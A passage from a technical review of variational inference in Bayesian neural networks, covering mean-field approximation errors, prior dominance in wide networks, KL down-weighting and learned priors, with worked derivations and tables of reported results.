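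On college-level science and mathematics questions unlike the training data, IVON with sampling was about as accurate as AdamW (41.8% against 42.1%) but far less overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.120 against 0.342. Sampling with an effective sample size five times that used in training raised accuracy to 42.9% and barely changed calibration. For text generation, *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) found that combining several models drawn from one IVON posterior improved results, though combining independently trained models improved them more.

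### Last-layer and rank-one methods

The most drastic saving is to keep every layer fixed except the last. The rest of the network turns an input into a vector of features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer is a linear model on those features. For regression with noise $s$ the posterior is exact, as in the one-weight example, with precision matrix

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}I.$$

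Variational inference can be applied to the last layer alone, which in a ResNet-50 holds about 2 million of the 25.6 million weights. The other layers keep ordinary weight decay. One pass through them gives the features, and sampling the last layer many times then adds almost no computation.

A last-layer method does not represent uncertainty about the features. If the network maps an unfamiliar animal to the features of a cat, its prediction is as confident as it would be for a real cat. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a last-layer Laplace approximation barely improved on plain SGD, lowering the negative log-likelihood from 0.288 to 0.284 and the calibration error from 0.040 to 0.033. IVON, which uses a distribution over all weights, reached 0.219 and 0.008.

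Rank-one methods keep some randomness in every layer. They learn one ordinary weight matrix $W$ and multiply it by two random vectors:

$$W_{\text{random}} = W \circ (r s^\top).$$

As in Flipout, the code multiplies the layer's inputs by $s$ and its outputs by $r$, but here the entries of $r$ and $s$ are Gaussians with learned means and spreads. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. The priors on $r$ and $s$ should have mean one, because a mean of zero would pull the whole layer towards zero. $W$ has a single value per entry and keeps ordinary weight decay. The weights cannot vary independently, because a draw can only rescale whole rows and columns of $W$.

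The table compares the options for one hidden 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a prediction that averages $S$ samples.

| Random part | Random numbers per draw | Passes per prediction | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 16.8 million | $S$ | Nothing |
| Rank-8 adapters | 65,536 | $S$ | The pretrained matrix |
| Rank-one factors | 8,192 | $S$ | The pattern of weights within the matrix |
| Last layer only | 0 | 1, plus $S$ cheap output layers | All hidden layers |

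## Errors from treating the weights as independent

Bayes by Backprop and IVON both give each weight its own Gaussian and ignore correlations between weights, because a full covariance matrix is impractical for large networks. For the 25.6 million weights of a ResNet-50, it would have about 330 trillion distinct entries. Ignoring the correlations makes the approximate posterior over the weights too narrow, so researchers usually describe the error as overconfidence, but the resulting predictions can be too uncertain. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved that for linear regression, the mean-field approximation is on average too uncertain on inputs like the training data.

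### Why the weights' variances are too small

Take a linear regression with two weights, noise $s = 1$, prior width $\sigma_p = 1$ and ten training points, all at $x = (1, 1)$. The data determine only the sum $w_1 + w_2$ and leave the difference as uncertain as it was under the prior. The posterior is a Gaussian whose precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance $\Sigma$) is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{s^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} I = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix},$$

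where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. It is a long thin ellipse with standard deviation 0.22 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1).

The best mean-field Gaussian has the same mean as the posterior. For a covariance $S$, the KL divergence is then $\frac12[\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda S) - \log\det S]$ plus a constant, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. If $S$ is diagonal, the minimum is at

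$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{jj}} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

The exact variance of each weight is 11/21, nearly six times its variance under $q$. The variance under $q$ is too small because the reverse KL divergence averages over draws from $q$ and heavily penalises those that land where the posterior is close to zero. An independent Gaussian with the exact variances would have a standard deviation of 0.72 along (1, 1), compared with 0.22 for the posterior. Its divergence from the posterior would be 3.89 nats, compared with 0.88 for $q$.

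Odgers and colleagues write the variances in a form that covers every case. Let $v_1, \dots, v_D$ be the axes of the posterior's ellipse (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, each of length one) and $\delta_q$ the posterior variance along $v_q$. With $c_{jq}$ for the square of the $j$-th entry of $v_q$,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \sum_{q=1}^{D} \frac{c_{jq}}{\delta_q}, \qquad \Sigma_{jj} = \sum_{q=1}^{D} c_{jq}\,\delta_q.$$

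For each weight, the $c_{jq}$ add up to one, so the mean-field variance is a weighted harmonic mean of the $\delta_q$ and the exact variance is their weighted arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so mean-field inference never overstates the variance of a single weight in this model. One small $\delta_q$ can make the harmonic mean much smaller, as 1/21 does here.

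### Too uncertain where the data lie

Without the noise, the predictive variance at an input $x$ is $x^\top \Sigma x$ for the exact posterior and $x^\top S x$ for the approximation.

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), where the data lie | 2/21 = 0.10 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1.91 |
| (1, −1), perpendicular to them | 2 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 0.09 |

Mean-field inference assigns the same uncertainty to both inputs. That uncertainty is almost twice as large as it should be at the input that appears ten times in the training data, and far too small at the input that is not in the data.

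The two ratios average to exactly one. Odgers and colleagues prove that this holds for any posterior covariance if the average runs over all the axes $v_q$. They offer no intuition for it, but a fairly simple scaling argument explains it. The sum of the ratios equals $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda S)$. If we multiply $S$ by a constant $c$, the divergence depends on $c$ through $\frac12[c\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda S) - D\log c]$. Rescaling cannot improve the best $S$, so the derivative at $c = 1$ is zero and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda S) = D$. In this sense the approximation has the right overall scale, and if it is too confident in some directions, it must be too uncertain in others.

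The main theorem is about which directions are which. It assumes a spherical prior, meaning the same $\sigma_p$ for every weight. Averaged over the training inputs, the predictive variance is $\mathrm{Tr}(X^\top X S)/N$. Substituting $X^\top X = s^2(\Lambda - I/\sigma_p^2)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda S) = D$ gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^\top S x_i = \frac{s^2}{N}\left(D - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{\sigma_p^2}\right).$$

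The same formula holds for the exact $\Sigma$, whose trace is at least as large. Subtracting the two,

$$\text{mean-field average} - \text{exact average} = \frac{s^2}{N\sigma_p^2}\bigl(\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma) - \mathrm{Tr}(S)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

The excess variance at the training inputs therefore equals the variance missing from the weights multiplied by $s^2/(N\sigma_p^2)$. This factor is the L2 coefficient $\lambda$ that matches the prior when the loss is half the mean squared error. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the traces are 1.05 and 0.18, so the excess is 0.087, the difference between 2/11 and 2/21.

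The theorem holds on average, so individual training inputs can show the opposite. It also assumes that the noise and the prior are correct and fixed. For test inputs spread equally in all directions, the old claim is right, because the average variance is the trace of the weights' posterior covariance, which mean-field inference underestimates.

### Many tied inputs

The excess becomes much larger with more weights. Suppose all $D$ inputs are always equal and the input vector still has length $\sqrt 2$, like (1, 1), so each entry is $\sqrt{2/D}$. The ten points add $20/D$ to each diagonal entry of $\Lambda$, so the mean-field variance at a training input is $2D/(D + 20)$. As $D$ grows, this approaches the prior variance of 2, while the exact variance stays at 2/21.

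| Number of weights | Exact | Mean-field | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 1.96 | 2 |

With 1,024 weights, the approximation is almost as uncertain as the prior. The ratio of approximate to exact posterior variance still averages one across directions, because the approximate variance is 2% too small in 1,023 directions and 20.6 times too large in the remaining one.

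Odgers and colleagues state this limit for inputs whose entries keep their size as $D$ grows, but their proof assumes a fixed posterior variance along the data, which requires inputs of fixed norm. If every entry stays at 1, the mean-field variance of each weight is 1/11 for any $D$, and the predictive variance is 1/11 of the prior's. The approximation is still very poor. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance at a training input is 93, while the exact value is below 0.1.

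Experiments follow the same pattern. Fitting a wavy curve with 16 fixed bell-shaped functions gave mean-field predictions close to the exact ones. With 1,024 functions, the exact prediction barely changed, but the mean-field intervals became much too wide. Real regression tasks with 500 such functions tested which factor, applied to the mean-field variances, best matched the exact predictions, using 15 random splits and several measures of distance. The best factor was below one on training data and similar test data, and higher, often above one, on test data from outside the training range. No single factor works for both kinds of data, though cooling the posterior does help on familiar inputs.

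Evidence from neural networks is limited so far. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks with IVON on the same one-dimensional data, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16. They call this result preliminary.

If training also learns the noise variance, the error affects that too. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, gave a second proof of the theorem. Maximising the ELBO sets the noise variance to the average squared residual plus the average predictive variance at the training inputs. In the example with 1,024 tied inputs, this second term is 1.96 instead of 0.10. The learned noise variance is therefore too large, and the mean prediction underfits. They also show that a learned prior variance is too small, since it depends on the trace. Both errors raise the implied weight decay $s^2/(N\sigma_p^2)$.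 They expect the bias to fade as the data set grows.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

In a linear model, exact predictive variance can only grow with distance from the mean of the data or from the origin. A non-linear network can also be uncertain in a gap between two groups of training points. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a mean-field Gaussian cannot represent this in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the line between inputs $p$ and $q$ passes through the origin, and $r$ lies on it closer to the origin than either, then

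$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

A second version of the theorem covers lines that are parallel to a coordinate axis and cross zero. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, it cannot exceed about 0.14 anywhere in the stretch the theorem covers. The bound holds for every setting of the means and variances, so changing the prior or optimiser cannot remove it.

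The cause is visible in the output layer. Fix the first layer and write $a_i(x)$ for the input to hidden unit $i$ and $u_i$ for its output weight. With independent weights, the variance of the output is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[u_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2$$

plus a constant from the bias. Each term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so the sum is convex and cannot bulge upwards in the middle. Correlated weights would add negative terms that allow a bulge. The randomness of the first layer contributes a second part, which is not convex but still obeys the bound. For Monte Carlo dropout without dropped inputs, that second part is zero and the variance is exactly convex.

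Foong and colleagues then checked that the exact posterior does not have this problem. They used two clusters of points in the plane and a network with 50 hidden units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the formula for an infinitely wide network agreed closely, and both gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at them.

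They also measured the effect on active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects the input with the most uncertain prediction to be labelled next. Each model started with five labelled points from a data set on ship propulsion and selected 50 more. The table gives the root-mean-square test error. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

| Hidden layers | Exact (infinite width), chosen | Exact, random | Mean-field, chosen | Mean-field, random |
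|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Choosing points by exact uncertainty cut the error by a factor of three. Choosing them by mean-field uncertainty in a network with one hidden layer did far worse than picking at random, because it kept selecting points at the edges of the data and skipped whole clusters near the middle.

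### Whether depth makes up for it

The harm shrinks with depth in that table. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that deep networks do not need correlated weights, because multiplying independent weights across several layers gives products that are correlated.

The two-weight regression shows how this works. Replace the single layer with two:

$$f(x) = u_1\,(x_1 + x_2) + u_2\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

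where the first layer's four weights are fixed at 1 or −1. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be independent, with variances 1/42 and 1/2. The predictive variance at (1, 1) is $4/42 = 2/21$, and at (1, −1) it is $4/2 = 2$. Both are exact.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that with three layers of weights, any two entries of the overall matrix can be correlated. A common structured approximation, the matrix-variate Gaussian, is a special case. Their result for ReLU-like networks is partial and holds near a given input. They also prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any well-behaved predictive distribution if it is wide enough. Foong and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the mean and variance.

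These theorems establish that a good mean-field distribution exists, but variational inference may still select a worse one. In the two-layer example, the first layer has to be almost free of noise. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a prior of width 1, its four weights add 18 nats to the KL term, whereas the whole penalty for independence in the one-layer model was 0.88 nats. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Foong and colleagues tested it by starting networks at a solution with the right uncertainty between clusters and then maximising the ELBO, and the uncertainty disappeared. Their deeper networks were often ten times too confident between clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, which agrees with the theorem of Odgers and colleagues.

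The strongest evidence that depth reduces the error from treating weights as independent comes from classification. Farquhar and colleagues drew Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples for networks of about 1,000 weights and fitted two Gaussians to them, one with correlations and one without. The Gaussian without correlations fitted much worse for shallow networks, but the gap shrank rapidly with depth. The test compared weights instead of predictions and was deliberately limited to one mode. They also collected ImageNet results, including two for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in ordinary training.

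| Network | Covariance | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | Diagonal | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | Low-rank | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | Diagonal | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | Low-rank | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

Farquhar and colleagues consider these results similar. That is fair for accuracy, but the diagonal version's calibration error is about twice as large. SWAG is also not variational inference, so the comparison tests the approximating family but not the variational objective.

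The two sides partly agree on regression. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) shows a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units that is clearly more uncertain between clusters, though less so than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Foong and colleagues scaled their priors differently, which may account for some of the disagreement.

### One mode at a time

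A Gaussian has a single peak whether or not the weights are correlated, so a full covariance matrix would not help it capture the posterior's other modes. Even a network with two hidden units has a posterior with several modes, and *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) uses such a network as a test case for samplers.

Covering 1,000 equally good modes instead of one would improve the ELBO by only $\log 1000 = 6.9$ nats, or 0.00014 per example with 50,000 training examples, so the ELBO gives little reason to look for more than one. The gain in predictions can be much larger, as it was for the mixture of five IVON posteriors on CIFAR-10.

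Normalising flows, which use a second neural network to transform a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution, can in principle represent several modes. But *Adaptive Heterogeneous Mixtures of Normalising Flows for Robust Variational Inference* (2025) notes that single flows often collapse onto some of the modes during training, and proposes mixtures of flows to fix this.

### Richer Gaussian families

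One compromise is a covariance $VV^\top + \mathrm{diag}(d)$, where $V$ has only a few columns. Harvey and colleagues proved that this family also overestimates the variance at the training inputs. Without the learned diagonal part, the variance is instead too small and the learned noise is too low. When they tested both versions on 20 data points with 1,024 features, the bias was still clear with 512 columns and vanished only as the number of columns approached 1,024.

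*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the directions from the data. It splits weight space into directions that, to first order, leave the loss on every training example unchanged and directions that change it, and learns one variance for each group. In the two-weight regression these groups are (1, −1) and (1, 1), so two variances reproduce the exact posterior. The method avoids storing the covariance matrix by drawing ordinary Gaussian noise and splitting it into the two parts with a least-squares solve.

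The table gives accuracy and negative log-likelihood. The CIFAR-10 network has about 220,000 weights and the Imagenette one, a ResNet-34, has 21.7 million.

| Data | Point estimate | IVON | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4%, 0.536 | 83.5%, 0.817 | 87.7%, 0.407 |
| Imagenette | 85.2%, 0.481 | 87.6%, 0.656 | 88.7%, 0.403 |

VIKING was also better at recognising unfamiliar images in most tests. When trained on pictures of clothing, a VIKING network scored 0.90 at telling them apart from handwritten digits, against 0.80 for IVON (guessing scores 0.5). But the IVON baseline looks weak, since Shen and colleagues reached 92.6% on CIFAR-10 with a network of similar size. The calibration errors reported in the paper are also hard to trust. It lists 0.704 for a last-layer Laplace network with 89.4% accuracy and 94.4% mean confidence, but the error can be at most 0.16 at that accuracy and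 confidence. Each training step needs several extra backward passes to solve the least-squares problem.

Wu and Blei (2024), in *Extending Mean-Field Variational Inference via Entropic Regularization*, allow any distribution but add a penalty on the dependence between weights. The method gives the exact posterior with no penalty and the mean-field solution with an infinite penalty. For $D$ weights with $n$ samples each, the basic algorithm averages over $n^{D-1}$ combinations, which is $10^{81}$ for Neal's 82 weights with ten samples each. It runs in reasonable time only for models with special structure, and they did not test it on neural networks.

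### Changing the objective

Score matching, Kim's replacement for the ELBO, compares gradients of log densities. It worked well on artificial targets with several peaks. When the target was a mixture of two Gaussians and $q$ a mixture of three, the final KL divergence, with the target as first argument, was about a tenth of that reached with the ELBO.

For large networks Kim uses a diagonal Gaussian, which has one peak under any objective. In linear regression, the new objective does not change the answer. Kim's update uses least squares to fit each weight's score under $q$, $-(w_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j^2$, to the posterior's score over draws from the current $q$. These draws are independent across weights, so the terms from other weights average out and the update settles at $1/\sigma_j^2 = \Lambda_{jj}$, the mean-field solution. Any advantage on real networks must come from the non-Gaussian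 shape of their posteriors or from easier optimisation.

Kim fine-tuned a Vision Transformer with 305 million weights on four image data sets, using a prior centred on the pretrained weights, and found a small advantage.

| Data | Error, ELBO | Error, score | Negative log-likelihood, ELBO | Negative log-likelihood, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 7.9% | 7.7% | 0.252 | 0.247 |
| Flowers | 12.7% | 12.0% | 0.512 | 0.493 |
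| Aircraft | 53.0% | 52.3% | 2.075 | 2.053 |
| Textures | 32.8% | 32.5% | 1.219 | 1.194 |

The log-likelihood improved by 1 to 4%, and calibration error on textures fell from 0.190 to 0.090. Each step took 0.43 seconds instead of 0.30 but used 2.3 GB of memory instead of 6.9 GB.

Kim also tried a normalising flow as the approximate posterior for a forecasting network, which meant shrinking the network to fewer than 5,000 weights. Score matching again gave a lower squared error than the ELBO on exchange rates, 0.29 against 0.36. The full-sized network with an independent Gaussian for each weight had a much lower error, 0.046.

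## Why over-parameterised networks fall back to the prior

In the regression with 1,024 tied inputs, mean-field inference gave the exact posterior mean but a variance close to the prior's. In neural networks, the mean can be wrong as well. When a network has far more weights than training examples, the ELBO may be highest for a $q$ that stays close to the prior regardless of the data, a failure known as prior dominance.

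### One loss per example, one divergence per weight

The variational objective $N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ adds up one loss for each of $N$ examples and one divergence for each of $D$ weights. The prior itself is always a candidate for $q$, with a KL divergence of zero. The best candidate $q^*$ must do at least as well, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p) \;\le\; N\,\mathbb{E}_p[L] - N\,\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[L] \;\le\; N\,\mathbb{E}_p[L],$$

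where the last step holds for classifiers because their loss is never negative.

If networks drawn from the prior assign about equal probability to ten classes, their loss is about $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats per example. With 50,000 examples, the KL divergence of the best $q$ is at most about 115,000 nats, however many weights the network has. For the 25.6 million weights of a ResNet-50, this limit averages 0.0045 nats per weight. A weight with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ under a prior with $\sigma_p = 0.2$ adds 1.04 nats to the KL divergence, so at most about 0.4% of the weights could be that far from the prior.

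A small share of the weights might be enough to fit the data. But the others, which stay at the prior, are random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, and they add noise to every layer.

### Units that return to the prior

In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a mean-field network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units to predict house prices in Boston. In 39 of the units, the output weight was almost certainly close to zero and the incoming weights all had exactly their prior distribution, so the predictions came from the other 11 units.

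Switching off a hidden unit can lower the KL term. For a unit with 13 inputs, as in the Boston data, and a prior of standard deviation 1, narrowing the output weight to $\sigma = 0.01$ around zero adds 4.1 nats. Keeping the 13 incoming weights at $\sigma = 0.1$ adds 23.5 nats, even if their means are zero. Once the output weight is zero, the incoming weights no longer affect the prediction, so they can return to the prior, which removes the 23.5 nats.

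During training, the likelihood of the training data first improved and then got worse while the ELBO kept rising. To check that this was not a failure of optimisation, Trippe and Turner generated data from a 50-unit network with weights drawn from the prior, and initialised the approximate posterior with means at the true weights and small variances. Many units still dropped out, though fewer with 100 data points than with five. With five data points, a Bayesian method should leave most output weights uncertain, but here the posterior was concentrated near zero.

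Trippe and Turner also compared three Gaussian families on six small regression tasks: one with a fixed spread, mean-field with learned spreads, and one with a full covariance matrix within each layer. Each family contains the one before it, but the full-covariance family did worst on all six tasks. On the yacht data, the average test log-likelihoods were −0.70, −1.00 and −2.26, in that order (higher is better). Trippe and Turner explain this by arguing that a network with a fixed spread cannot switch units off. The evidence for this is thin, because the first two families differed little on the other five tasks, and the third could not use the local reparameterisation trick, so its gradients were noisier during training.

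Dropped units also harm predictions. In *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues fitted a similar network to 200 of the Boston data points, and only four of its 50 units modelled the data. Deleting the other 46 improved the test score, because their output weights were not exactly zero and some of their random output had reached the predictions.

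### Proofs for wide networks

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) that the collapse becomes complete as networks grow wider. Their networks have $H$ units per hidden layer, a standard Gaussian prior on every weight and a factor $1/\sqrt{H}$ in front of each layer's sum, which keeps the prior over functions stable as $H$ grows. The result requires an odd non-linearity, $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$, such as tanh. For a fixed data set with Gaussian noise, the predictions of the best mean-field $q$ converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior converges to a different limit, which fits the data.

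The L2 penalty inside the KL term drives the proof. With one hidden layer and independent weights, the mean output is $1/\sqrt{H}$ times the product of the mean output weights and the mean unit outputs. If all incoming weights have mean zero, an odd non-linearity gives mean unit outputs of zero, so the unit outputs can be no larger on average than the incoming means allow. The KL divergence contains $\frac12\|\mu\|^2$, so the means of either layer have a length of at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Multiplying the two gives, for an input $x$ with $d$ entries,

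$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{H}}\left(1 + \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Comparing the best $q$ with the prior shows that the KL divergence between them stays below a constant that does not depend on $H$. The mean prediction therefore shrinks to zero as the network widens.

The bound is far too loose for networks of ordinary width. If the KL divergence is 1,000 nats and $\|x\|^2 = d$, even a sharper version guarantees a mean below 0.1 only at widths of about 89 million units or more. The limit on the KL divergence also grows with $N$, so the width of a network with one hidden layer must grow faster than $N^2$ for the theorem to apply, and the width of deeper networks must grow faster still. In experiments, the collapse occurred at much smaller widths. With two data points labelled −1 and 1, the mean predictions were within about 0.01 of zero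 at widths above 1,000.

ReLU is not odd, and the theorem fails for it. If every output weight has a mean of $1/\sqrt{H}$ and everything else stays at the prior, the KL divergence is only half a nat at any width, but the mean prediction is the average output of a ReLU unit, which changes with the input. Coker and colleagues built a data set on which such a $q$ beats any constant prediction. On real data, their wide ReLU networks did not always approach the prior, but they did fit worse than narrow ones.

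Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, solved a simpler case exactly. Their network has one hidden layer and no non-linearity,

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{H} b_m\, a_m^\top x,$$

with prior variance $1/d$ for each entry of $a_m$ and $1/H$ for each $b_m$. They assume inputs rescaled to be uncorrelated with mean square 1. They prove that the best mean-field $q$ has at most one active hidden unit, meaning one whose weights have non-zero means. The means affect the average prediction only through the sum of $b_m a_m$, and the L2 penalty on them is smallest if a single unit carries that sum.

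Past a certain width no unit is active. With $R$ for the least-squares coefficients and $s$ for the noise, this happens when

$$H > \frac{N^2\,\|R\|^2}{s^4\, d}.$$

For a network with one input, a least-squares slope of 1, $s = 1$ and 100 training points, the threshold is 10,000 units. Just above that width, the variational prediction at $x = 1$ has mean 0 and variance 0.98, whereas the exact posterior prediction of a very wide network has mean 0.99 and variance 0.01.

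### A KL weight below one

The common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a factor $\beta < 1$:

$$N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Dividing the objective by $\beta$ shows that this is the same as counting every example $1/\beta$ times.

It also weakens the L2 penalty on the means, which becomes $\beta\mu^2/2\sigma_p^2$. Dividing by $N$ and comparing with $\frac{\lambda}{2}\mu^2$ gives the corrected conversion

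$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{N\sigma_p^2}, \qquad \sigma_p^2 = \frac{\beta}{N\lambda}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $N = 50{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the matching prior variance is $0.1/25 = 0.004$, so $\sigma_p = 0.063$, compared with 0.2 without the KL weight. Keeping $\sigma_p = 0.2$ with $\beta = 0.1$ gives an effective weight decay of 0.00005, ten times weaker than intended.

The spreads change too. For a weight with curvature $h$, the best spread now satisfies

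$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{N h}{\beta} + \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}.$$

The weight with $\sigma = 0.05$ had a precision of 375 from the data and 25 from the prior. If the curvature stays the same, setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the data's contribution to 3,750. The matched prior has a precision of 250, so the total is ten times the old one and $\sigma$ falls to 0.016. Matching the decay therefore sharpens the likelihood and the original prior by the same factor, giving a cold posterior with $T = \beta$.

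Mildly down-weighting the KL term may barely change the error. Tomczak and colleagues tried $\beta = 0.5$ on handwritten digits, and a network with 400 units per layer had an error of 2.43%, compared with 2.42% with the full KL term.

### How small the KL weight has to be

Zhang and Randrianarisoa answered this for their linear network by letting $\beta$ shrink with the width as $\tau/H^c$. They call $\beta$ a temperature, but they apply it to the likelihood alone. The mean and the variance respond at different speeds. The mean leaves zero once $\beta$ falls below

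$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\cdot\frac{N\,\|R\|}{s^2\sqrt{d}},$$

which is 0.1 for a million units in the example with 100 training points. The variance does not move until $\beta$ is of order $1/H$, about a thousand times smaller at that width.

The table gives the limits for very wide networks in their simulation, which had 40 data points, two inputs and a noise variance of 20. The test input has length 1.

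| KL weight $\beta$ | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{H}$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\tau/\sqrt{H}$, $\tau$ below the threshold | Between 0 and 2.051 | 0.5 |
| Between $1/\sqrt{H}$ and $1/H$ | 2.051 | 0.5 |
| $\tau/H$ | 2.051 | Between 0 and 0.5 |
| Shrinks faster than $1/H$ | 2.051 | 0 |
| Exact posterior | 1.026 | 0.25 |

The prior variance is 0.5 and the least-squares prediction is 2.051. A suitable $\tau$ recovers the exact mean in the second row and the exact variance in the fourth, but no schedule of this form recovers both, because the mean has already passed the right value by the time the variance starts to fall.

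How much this matters depends on the data. The exact mean is the least-squares prediction multiplied by $N/(N + s^2 d)$. This factor is one half in the simulation, where the data are weak, and 0.99 in the example with 100 points and $s = 1$. In that example, a KL weight of order $1/H$ gives the right variance and a mean that is off by only 1%. Convergence is also slow near the second transition. With $c = 0.95$, the variance fell to 0.29 at about 1,000 units, close to the exact 0.25, and had risen back only to 0.356 at 268 million units.

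These results describe the best possible $q$ in a linear network. It is an open question whether gradient descent finds this $q$ in a wide network, and whether the same two transitions occur with ReLU units.

### Learning the prior variance from the ELBO

Another response is to let the data choose the prior. The ELBO depends on $\sigma_p$ only through the KL term, and setting the derivative to zero gives

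$$\sigma_p^2 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2\right).$$

In the one-weight regression, where $q$ can equal the posterior, alternating this update with refitting $q$ leads to $\sigma_p = 2.0$, the same answer as MacKay's evidence method. This procedure also gives a weight-decay coefficient, $\lambda = 1/(N\sigma_p^2)$, without a validation set.

Setting the prior's width by formula has often worked badly in large networks, where $q$ is a poor approximation to the posterior. If every weight is already at the prior, the formula returns the width unchanged. Blundell and colleagues also failed to learn the prior by gradient descent, though they gave no figures. *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which the update can set the parameters of an overly flexible prior equal to those of $q$, making the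 KL divergence zero and removing the regularisation.

Tomczak and colleagues gave each weight its own prior mean $m_j$, with a Gaussian prior on $m_j$ centred on zero. The best distribution over $m_j$ has a closed form, and substituting it into the ELBO removes $m_j$. Apart from an added constant, the KL term changes only in its L2 penalty on each mean, which becomes $r\mu_j^2/2\sigma_p^2$, with $r$ between 0 and 1. They recommend $r = 0.05$ as a default. With $\sigma_p = 0.2$ and 50,000 examples, this lowers the effective weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000025 but leaves the pull on the spreads unchanged.

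This keeps a zero-mean Gaussian prior on each weight, with variance $\sigma_p^2/r$, as averaging over $m_j$ shows. The new objective equals the ordinary ELBO for that wider prior minus an extra penalty on wide spreads, so it is a looser bound on the same evidence. The improvement probably comes from the penalty, which allows large means without large noise. The weaker pull on the means also let the biases of unused ReLU units fall to about −2, which shuts the units off and stops their noise from reaching the output.

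The table gives the test error of a ResNet-18 trained with each method. Learning only the prior variances corresponds to keeping the prior means at zero.

| Data | Ordinary mean-field | Learned prior variances | Learned prior means | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 53.8% | 40.4% | 47.9% |
| House numbers | 5.7% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| STL-10 | 66.6% | 64.9% | 39.8% | 29.3% |

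Learning the means was by far the more useful of the two. Plain MAP training was still far better on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, as expected if the ratio of weights to examples is the problem. The MAP baselines are weak on the other data sets too. Shen and colleagues later reached 7.4% error on CIFAR-10 with IVON and a much smaller network.

### Weighting the likelihood by D/N

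Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, showed that learning the prior variance fails because the ELBO itself prefers the wrong solution. Their $q$ is even simpler than a mean-field Gaussian, with one shared $\sigma$ for all weights. For a regression on $D$ random features and a prior variance of 1, the best value is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{D}{D + t/s^2},$$

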